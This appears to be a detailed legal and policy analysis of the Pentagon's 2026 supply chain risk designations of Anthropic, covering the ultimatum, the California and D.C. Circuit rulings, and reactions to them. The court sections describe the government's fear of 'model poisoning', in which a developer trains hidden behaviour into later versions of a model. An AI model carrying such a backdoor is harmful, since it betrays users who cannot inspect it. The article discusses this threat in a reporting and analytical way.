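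The objection to surveillance would still apply to a better model. As an example, Amodei wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record usually reveals little. To turn millions of them into profiles, analysts would once have had to match names, places and dates by hand, and the labour this took was enough to protect most people from being profiled. An AI model could do the matching for everyone, "automatically and at massive scale".

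Every step in this example may be legal, so the "any lawful use" term could not satisfy Anthropic. The company thought the law allowed too much, because lawmakers had written it before anyone could analyse data so cheaply. It was not accusing the Pentagon of planning to break the law. In the emails, Amodei also raised Anthropic's technical worry that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

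The Pentagon's argument about authority is strongest here. If the law on bought data is out of date, Congress can change it, and Amodei himself mentioned that members of both parties there had opposed the practice. It is not obvious why a company should settle the matter in a procurement contract. But Anthropic was only declining to supply its own product for one purpose. The Pentagon could still buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

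### The question about the Maduro operation

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the president of Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the Washington court, the company later raised concerns with Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the military, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Bot Mutiny describes these reports in its summary of the court's opinion.

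Michael's account is less detailed but more critical. He said an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, questioning whether it was proper to use Claude in a military operation. In his view, the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use. He wrote that the comment had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Participants in a Lawfare podcast also said the company's questions had alarmed the Pentagon.

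Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that operation. He also said publicly on 26 February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

It remains unclear what the executive asked. Lin found that the government's record did not show whether the question was about Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop Claude's use. But Katsas described the episode as a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered an operation that was still under way, and thought it had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would work when needed.

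The evidence better supports Lin's description. A question to a contractor is not a threat to withdraw a product, and if Michael was right that the contract clearly allowed the use, the bans did not block the operation. The Pentagon's alarm is still understandable, because it apparently heard about the question through a contractor while it was already arguing with Anthropic over who should decide such things. But the episode cannot have started that argument, because the Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses" more than three months before the raid.

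### The ultimatum and the president's order

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, also attended, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", although the 180-day period in his own January memorandum ran until 8 July.

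Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, and to cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. He said the Pentagon might use it to designate Anthropic as essential to national security and make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

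Amodei confirmed both threats in his statement of 26 February and called them "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as indispensable. The combination made some sense as bargaining, because Hegseth could exclude Claude if the military could manage without it and compel Anthropic to supply it if not. It made less sense as a security judgement, because a department that seriously feared sabotage would hardly want to force a company it suspected to keep supplying it. The administration chose exclusion and did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

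Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the term. He added that the department had the right to choose its contractors and that he would prefer to keep serving it with the two safeguards in place.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. Agencies that already used its products, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase them out. If Anthropic did not help during that period, he said he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the supply chain risk designation and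 that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

The Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about weapons and surveillance, but Trump's order also required agencies with no role in either to stop using Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, suspended access the same day. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. In early March, offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products from their systems. About eight months later, Commerce approved two export packages that named the company as a partner.

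Michael and Amodei were still negotiating while this happened. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notice. The Pentagon also cancelled the agreement worth up to $200 million. On 26 March, Lin blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's measures under one of the two statutes. The agencies had by then been acting on the order for about four weeks.

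### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails on their models for government users in unclassified settings, according to the technology site Built In, but Anthropic had not. Hegseth could therefore tell Amodei with some justification that the Pentagon had alternatives, at least for unclassified work.

Later on 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the Pentagon had agreed to use his company's models as well. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) reported that the deal was "supposedly subject to the very same restrictions" that had got Anthropic banned. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that OpenAI claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic had wanted, and more guardrails besides.

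This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's memorandum, under which every AI contract was to permit any lawful use. OpenAI may have accepted the term and relied on other kinds of protection. In a message to his staff, which the news site The Information later published, Amodei mentioned a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on. He dismissed it as "safety theater" and called much of what the two had told the public "just straight up lies". Amodei was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so his opinion of the deal needs independent support.

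If the layer restricts what OpenAI's models will do, it is closer to what Michael said he feared than Anthropic's bans were, because a technical control, unlike a contract clause, can stop a model from working. The Pentagon may have found it acceptable because OpenAI did not claim a right to forbid anything lawful. If the layer restricts very little, OpenAI gave the Pentagon roughly what Anthropic had refused. A group of employees at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google nonetheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeal, in their personal capacities.

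## The first designation and the California ruling against it

The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic in March 2026, and the company had to challenge their use in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of the military's most sensitive computer systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that statute in the federal court for Northern California and won.

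### How section 3252 works

Congress created this power in the defence authorisation act for 2011. The military was buying information technology from an increasingly global industry, and lawmakers feared that suppliers could introduce "counterfeit or malicious code". For example, a network switch might secretly copy messages to a foreign intelligence service. The Pentagon would want to exclude the manufacturer quickly, perhaps without revealing how it had found out.

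The current U.S. Code section *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* defines such a risk narrowly, as the risk that an "adversary" could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a covered system to spy on it or degrade it. Covered systems are national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The law does not define "adversary", but the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

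Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must:

1. consult procurement or other relevant officials
2. determine in writing that national security requires the exclusion as a way of reducing the risk, and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available
3. notify the responsible committees of Congress, summarising the risk assessment and explaining which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not do

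A Pentagon regulation also calls for a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress removed the same requirement from the statute in December 2024, but the regulation remained.

Section 3252 gives a supplier no right to a hearing before it is excluded. Contractors normally get notice and a chance to respond before the government bars them from future work. Lin, the judge in Anthropic's case, presumed that Congress left out these protections because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no due process rights under the US Constitution. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

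An exclusion bars the supplier from purchases for covered systems, whether it sells to the Pentagon directly or through another company. The Pentagon can tell a contractor building a command system not to put the supplier's product in it. But the contractor can still use the product in the rest of its business, and other government agencies can still buy it. In his announcement of 27 February, Hegseth went much further and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

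### The complaint and the March injunction

On 9 March, Anthropic sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and more than a dozen other agencies and their heads, including the Commerce Department and Lutnick. It claimed that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it due process. It also argued that Hegseth had broken section 3252 and acted without a reasoned basis, that the other agencies had imposed a penalty no law authorised, and that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

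Microsoft, a group of retired senior officers and former heads of the military services, and civil liberties organisations filed briefs in the case. By then Anthropic had heard from more than a hundred business customers worried about dealing with it. One partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

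On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order preserving the status quo until the court decides the case. She found that Anthropic was likely to win its free speech and due process claims, and that the government had not shown that the company's conduct met the definition of a supply chain risk. According to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), she called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Tillman (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* that the national security rationale seemed questionable to her and that the ban appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic.

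The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's order and the Pentagon from enforcing either the designation or Hegseth's ban on contractors. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could ask a higher court to suspend it. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension, so the injunction took effect and lasted until the final judgment five months later.

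### The judgment of 27 August

Both sides then asked for summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, covered the 30 July hearing for Lawfare. James Harlow of the Justice Department argued for the government and Michael Mongan for Anthropic. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

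#### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that Anthropic had only been negotiating a contract and that no speech was at issue. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been arguing publicly about how far the government should use advanced AI, and speech on a subject of that importance does not lose protection when the subject comes up in a negotiation.

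She relied on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic in his post of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". In his memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael held it against the company that it had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly. It also pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements, which would be strange if the statements were the real grievance. Lin answered that Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years while the Pentagon gave it security clearances, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She thought Michael had quietly sought a deal while Trump and Hegseth punished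 the company in public.

The timing proves less than Lin suggested. Amodei's statement of 26 February both criticised and refused the Pentagon's demand, so punishment the next day could have been a response to either. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because he listed the company's conduct in the press separately from its contract terms and wrote that this conduct had increased the risk.

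Harlow also argued for applying the *Pickering* framework, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case. It gives the government more freedom to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the framework did not fit a government-wide ban combined with a threat to other companies. Even if it did apply, she wrote, the measures went far beyond what the risk of a sabotaged model could justify. She asked Harlow whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. He noted that the Supreme Court had not recognised this as a legitimate interest, but he would not rule out every argument for it.

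Lin also considered what the government did afterwards. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. Harlow objected that these events came after the decision and were outside the record. The reported deployment is still awkward for the government because the agency is part of the Pentagon, so a disagreement between departments would not explain why it was using a model from a suspected saboteur.

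#### No notice or chance to respond

A company can bring a due process claim when the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing and that the company could ask the Pentagon to reconsider within 30 days. Lin gave the revenue figures little weight because they came from the period after her injunction. She also held that a chance to object afterwards was not enough unless the government had urgent reasons to act first, and it had not shown any.

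Lin relied partly on a decision that the appeals court in Washington had issued nine days earlier. That court ruled that the Pentagon should have given a company called Hesai notice and a chance to respond before putting it on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Lin saw no principled reason to give Anthropic less.

An earlier hearing would probably have changed the Pentagon's case. The government could have learned in March, by asking Anthropic, that the company had no access to deployed models. Once Anthropic explained this in court, the government stopped relying on Michael's main warning, that the company might interfere with Claude during an operation.

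#### The meaning of supply chain risk

Michael argued in his memorandum that the contract terms themselves were the risk because they would give Anthropic "an operational veto". Lin rejected this reading. She wrote that Section 3252 is about covert acts such as hacking and sabotage, and that Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

In court the government instead said it feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would train hidden behaviour into a future version of Claude. Harlow said that the Pentagon could take a rifle apart to check that it met the specification, but could not inspect an AI model that way, and each new version gave the developer another opportunity to add such behaviour. The Pentagon therefore had to trust its AI suppliers, and it no longer trusted Anthropic because of the company's refusal, its public statements and an executive's question about a military operation.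 The government added that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about such risks.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found no specific reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. Any AI developer could hide something in a model, but Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public. Mongan argued that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything and then gone ahead with the sabotage.

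Mongan's argument is persuasive against the idea of a secret enemy, but Harlow also described a supplier that acts on its own moral views when it trains a model. A military customer could reasonably worry about that, but the words Congress chose, "adversary", "sabotage" and "maliciously", describe it poorly. Even the Washington court, which upheld the parallel exclusion under a broader definition in the 2018 law, had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

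#### Steps the Pentagon skipped

Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees lacked the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. The obvious alternative was to use the ordinary procurement process to stop buying Claude. The government told the court that this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had never raised the problem in his memorandum, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. The rule she cited as an example exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it was an imperfect one, but the Pentagon had not explained why ordinary measures would fail.

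The risk assessment also came from the wrong office. The regulation assigns it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it. He said that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation. Michael was judging whether Anthropic was a security threat while negotiating with it for the Pentagon. This conflict of roles was more serious than the choice of office, which might look like a technicality because Congress had already dropped the requirement from the statute.

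The government argued that all these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. Lin would not assume that Hegseth and Congress would have acted the same way with fuller information.

#### Reasons that came after the decision

Hegseth announced on Friday 27 February that he was ordering the designation. Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. The government argued that an official may prefer an outcome before the formal process begins, and cited a Supreme Court case in which an agency had done so. Lin noted that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider the question.

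The Pentagon's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in new versions. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, which made the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a genuine and reasoned basis.

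#### The orders to contractors and agencies

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorised the ban and argued that the post announcing it had no legal effect. Lin ruled on the ban anyway, because Hegseth had never withdrawn it and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by not renewing contracts. Several law firms had already advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

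The other agencies described their removal of Claude as "internal IT housekeeping", but Lin found that many had openly said they were carrying out Trump's order. She ruled that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had imposed a sanction without legal authority. The Commerce Department and four others won on that claim because the record showed only interim steps, though Commerce still lost on free speech and due process. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers because it had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing.

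### What the judgment covers

In a separate order the same day, Lin declared the measures unlawful. She set aside the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the agencies' actions under Trump's order. She also permanently barred the government from carrying out the directives. Trump was not a defendant, so the injunction applies to the agencies that would have to act on his order. Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day delay because it had been under the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

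The Pentagon could still lawfully choose another AI supplier, as the government technology publication MeriTalk also reported. It had never stopped moving away from Claude, and Harlow told Lin in July that the Pentagon expected to finish the move by 30 September.

Lin also sent the designation back to the Pentagon, which can try again. Harlow predicted that the Pentagon would correct any procedural errors and reach the same decision, but Mongan saw no lawful way for it to do so. Correcting the procedural errors alone would not be enough, because Lin also found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the law's definition.

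The judgment did not affect the designation under the 2018 law, which only the Washington court can review, so Claude could remain excluded from Pentagon systems. The ruling helped Anthropic mainly outside the Pentagon. Contractors could use Claude in their non-Pentagon work without defying Hegseth, and civilian agencies could no longer cite Trump's order as a reason to avoid the company. The ruling already applied to Commerce when the department approved Anthropic's two export packages in November.

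### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

On 2 April the government appealed against the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court first gave the Justice Department until 30 April to explain why the injunction should be overturned, according to 1News (2026). On 22 April the government asked the court to put the appeal on hold until the Washington court had ruled. The Ninth Circuit agreed and gave the government 21 days after the Washington case ends to file a motion on how to proceed. Lin declined to pause her own case.

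The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse described the Ninth Circuit case as ongoing in October. Anthropic's request for a rehearing in Washington may have extended the wait, since the Washington case was not clearly over while the request was pending.

That appeal concerns only the temporary order, so the government would need to file a new appeal to overturn the August judgment. The Clearinghouse's summary, last revised on 19 October, does not mention one. The government normally has 60 days to appeal in a civil case, which would have given it until 26 October, so it may have filed after that revision.

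## The second designation and the Washington appeal

Lin's judgment struck down one of the two legal grounds for keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. The other ground was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review exclusions under that law, and on 25 September 2026 it upheld this one two to one. The Pentagon needs only one valid ground, so the exclusion was still in force in November, when the Commerce Department approved the two export packages that name Anthropic.

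### What the 2018 law allows

Congress passed the law after a scare over antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky Lab. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's products because it feared that the Russian government could use them for spying. Those agencies could not use Section 3252, which covers only the military and its national security systems. The 2018 law gives a similar power to the head of any federal agency and applies to nearly all information technology, including software and cloud services.

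An agency head who wants to exclude a supplier must normally:

1. obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's senior procurement and information officers
2. notify the supplier, which then has 30 days to object
3. determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available
4. notify the responsible committees of Congress

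Section 3252 gives a supplier no such chance to object. But even under the 2018 law, an agency head can exclude a supplier before giving it that chance if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. He must then send the notice as soon as practicable, consider the supplier's answer and change his decision if necessary. Hegseth used this urgent procedure.

A supplier has 60 days to challenge its exclusion and must do so directly in the D.C. Circuit, without a trial. The judges review the agency's written record. They can set the exclusion aside if it is arbitrary, lacks substantial support in the record, breaches the required procedure or violates the Constitution. Anthropic filed its petition there on 9 March (Anthropic, 2026), the same day it sued in California.

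#### Two definitions of risk

Congress reused much of section 3252's wording when it defined a supply chain risk in 2018, but it made several changes.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
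| At what stage | "design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation, or maintenance" | The same stages, plus "disposition, or retirement" |
| What they might affect | "a covered system", meaning a national security system | "covered articles", meaning information technology in general |
| To what end | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the article's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

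An American company that argues with the Pentagon in public is hard to describe as an "adversary", but it is a "person". The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" has a less clear effect. To subvert a system is to undermine it. "Manipulate" can be as sinister, as when a trader manipulates a market, but it can also mean to shape or handle something, as a potter manipulates clay.

### From the March determination to the June refusal

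Hegseth signed his determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a notice by email the next day. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. That limit ran out on 2 September.

Anthropic therefore went to court before it had seen Hegseth's reasons, which came with a supplemental notice on 19 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the factual basis was Michael's four-page memorandum, in which he called the company a "hostile party".

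On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It pointed out that the Pentagon was forbidding contractors to use Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The court refused on 8 April. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of a court managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict".

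That left the merits undecided. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". They expedited the case and asked both sides to address whether the court had jurisdiction, whether the government had taken "specific covered procurement actions" against Anthropic, and whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery.

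The first two issues are connected. The 2018 law lets a supplier challenge certain purchasing decisions, such as an order to a contractor not to use its product. If Hegseth had only put a label on Anthropic, there might have been nothing for the court to review. This did not stop the case, and the court went on to decide the merits. Delivery mattered more in the end. Lin had focused on the fact that Anthropic could do nothing to Claude after delivery, while the Washington majority focused on what the company could do before delivery.

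The judges made their views fairly clear at the hearing on 19 May. Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". The government conceded in the California case that rival models are no different in this respect, so Katsas's and Rao's remarks could justify excluding Anthropic only if there were also a particular reason to distrust the company.

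Anthropic had meanwhile answered the supplemental notice and asked Hegseth to reconsider. He refused on 3 June, two weeks after the hearing. The company filed a second petition, apparently to challenge this refusal, and on 24 June the court joined it to the first. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that the judges ordered another round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary. The majority later used Hegseth's refusal to excuse the lack of notice in March.

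### The ruling of 25 September

Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Rao, and Henderson dissented. The D.C. Circuit rejected every part of Anthropic's challenge.

#### The meaning of "manipulate"

The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product so as to "deny" its function. When Claude refuses a request because of its training, the Pentagon loses a function it wanted. The majority considered that enough to bring Claude within the law's definition.

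Anthropic answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The majority accepted that old versions stay as they are but considered this irrelevant. It reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it would need new versions, and Anthropic would shape each of them.

Henderson interpreted "manipulate" based on the words before it. Congress listed sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she read "otherwise manipulate" to mean other deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes, according to Bot Mutiny's account of her dissent.

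The drafting history supports the majority. Congress could have copied the wording of section 3252 but replaced both "adversary" and "subvert" with broader terms. But the majority's reading makes much of the list pointless. If any shaping of a product that limits its use counts as manipulation, Congress had no reason to mention sabotage or malice. The reading is also hard to limit. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon mapping software with a licence for 500 users and designs the program to block a 501st. The company has designed its product to deny a use, so it might be a supply chain risk under the majority's definition.

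The majority's best answer is that meeting the definition is only the first step. An agency head must also find that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder measure would be enough, and nobody could honestly make those findings about a user limit. The strength of this protection depends on how closely judges check the findings.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published in Lawfare, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling. He argued that Congress's own words point to a different set of threats, though he acknowledged that such legislative history cannot settle a case alone. The history seems especially useful here, because a dictionary lists both senses of "manipulate" without showing which one Congress meant.

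#### Whether good intentions matter

The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" in limiting Claude, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

There is a practical argument for this approach. If software doesn't carry out a commander's order, the commander has the same problem whether its maker is working for an adversary or objects on moral grounds. Motives are also hard to prove, and a security official who had to wait for proof of malice might act too late. The 2018 law concerns the risk of harm, so it can apply before any harm occurs.

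Henderson worried that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier that wanted some limit on its product would have an incentive to keep quiet about it during negotiations, though a law against hidden sabotage should discourage such silence. The Pentagon would be better informed if its suppliers could state their objections safely.

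#### Less intrusive measures

Hegseth could exclude Claude only if milder measures were not reasonably available. The majority thought, as the government had argued in California, that if the Pentagon merely stopped buying Claude, its contractors could still use it. Hegseth could have reviewed the contractors' uses one by one, but he chose "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of doing so.

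This is a sensible reason for a broad rule, because a large contractor may use an AI model in dozens of places, some of them buried in products from its suppliers, and the Pentagon would have to ask about each. But it isn't evidence that Hegseth had weighed the alternatives in March. Lin, who examined the parallel designation of the same date, found no evidence that anyone had. The majority was more willing to assume that the choice had been carefully considered.

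The exclusion's exact reach is also uncertain. In the California case, the Justice Department said contractors could use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. It said they could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Those assurances concerned the section 3252 designation. The Washington majority referred to Claude's integration into Pentagon systems "by the Department or its contractors", which does not settle whether a contractor's programmer may still use Claude as a tool.

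#### Notice before the decision

Anthropic argued that there had been no real emergency and that Hegseth should have let it respond first. The majority held that any error in skipping the notice was harmless, so it did not need to decide whether he had been entitled to skip it. Anthropic had received the Pentagon's materials on 19 March and answered them, and Hegseth had then refused to change his mind. Because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier one would have gone better.

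Courts often excuse procedural errors that made no difference, and sending the case back for Hegseth to refuse a third time might have achieved little. But the reasoning is weak because Hegseth judged the challenge himself, three months after publicly announcing his decision. An official is much more likely to listen before he has committed himself. If a later refusal always cures the missing notice, an agency head risks nothing by skipping it without good cause.

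#### Due process

The majority also rejected Anthropic's Fifth Amendment claim. It held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to give notice and a chance to respond after the exclusion.

Some facts fit poorly with such urgency. The Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic about the contract since September 2025, and it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The government's later argument about new versions could explain the continued use, because if the danger lay in the next model, the Pentagon could keep running the Claude it had while urgently blocking new ones. But until late March, Michael had put most weight on interference during an operation, so this does not explain a decision on 3 March well.

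The majority's position is also hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's own decision in August that Hesai should have had notice first. The day after that decision, Anthropic's lawyers wrote to the judges about a new legal authority, presumably the Hesai decision, and the government replied a week later. In asking for a rehearing, Anthropic complained that it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The D.C. Circuit had held in 2001 that the State Department must normally warn certain groups before designating them as terrorist organisations.

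#### Free speech

All sides agreed that Amodei's public arguments about AI safety were protected speech. The majority found no causal link between that speech and the exclusion. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic would not accept a contract term the department considered essential.

Lin had found the opposite about the parallel designation, relying partly on the same memorandum. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic cited Hegseth's public references to its "sanctimonious rhetoric", "defective altruism" and "ideology". These remarks show that he resented the company's statements, but they do not establish that he would have acted differently if it had refused the term without public comment. He had threatened the designation in private on 24 February unless Anthropic accepted the term. The majority's view on this point is at least as plausible as Lin's.

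The majority held that the security risk came from Anthropic's power to train new versions of Claude, but also that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to sign the contract. These holdings are hard to reconcile, since signing would not have reduced that power at all. The government can argue that the refusal revealed how Anthropic was likely to use its power. But that makes the security finding a judgement about the company's character and opinions, which is uncomfortably close to the retaliation claim the majority had rejected.

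Henderson's reading of the statute would have been enough to decide the case for Anthropic without settling either constitutional question.

### How both rulings can stand

Four weeks before the Washington ruling, Lin had held on much the same facts that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute her conclusions about section 3252, but held that they did not control a case under the broader 2018 definition.

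The two rulings are consistent on the statutory question. Section 3252 required the government to show a risk of subversion by an adversary, and Lin saw only a company that had stated its terms openly. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, the government had to show a risk that some person would shape a product to deny a use of it. A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks meets the second definition but not the first. If Henderson were right about "manipulate", the two definitions would mean nearly the same thing in a case like this, and the Pentagon would have lost both times.

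Lin saw retaliation and a denial of due process, while the Washington majority saw neither. The definitions cannot explain this constitutional disagreement, because the First and Fifth Amendments apply in the same way to both designations and Hegseth announced his decision in a single post. Both rulings can take effect because each court reviewed a different official act and neither has authority over the other. The Supreme Court could resolve the conflict, but no appeal had reached it by November.

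Soon after Hegseth's announcement, Lawfare published an analysis predicting serious legal trouble for the government. It acknowledged that Claude raised real questions about reliability, but argued that the designation went beyond what the statute allowed and that Hegseth's public statements might already have doomed the government's defence. The forecast was accurate for the California case but poor for the Washington one, where the judges gave those statements little weight.

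### Reactions to the Washington ruling

Supporters of the Pentagon welcomed the decision as common sense. Eastman (2026) wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, that the ruling affirmed Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. But Anthropic had never disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. It objected to the use of a security law that also bars the company from other contractors' products and marks it as a danger.

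Technology companies were more worried about the precedent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had already joined three other associations in a brief supporting Anthropic. Within hours of the ruling, Jones (2026) set out the association's concern in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*. A week later, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the result troubling because it widened the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and created more uncertainty for contractors.

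CCIA's complaint about uncertainty has substance, although the group represents sellers, who naturally prefer a narrow law. Before September, a software company could assume it was safe from the 2018 law if it hid nothing and meant no harm. The majority removed both assurances, and its opinion offers no obvious way to distinguish Anthropic's restrictions from the ordinary limits that most software suppliers build into their products.

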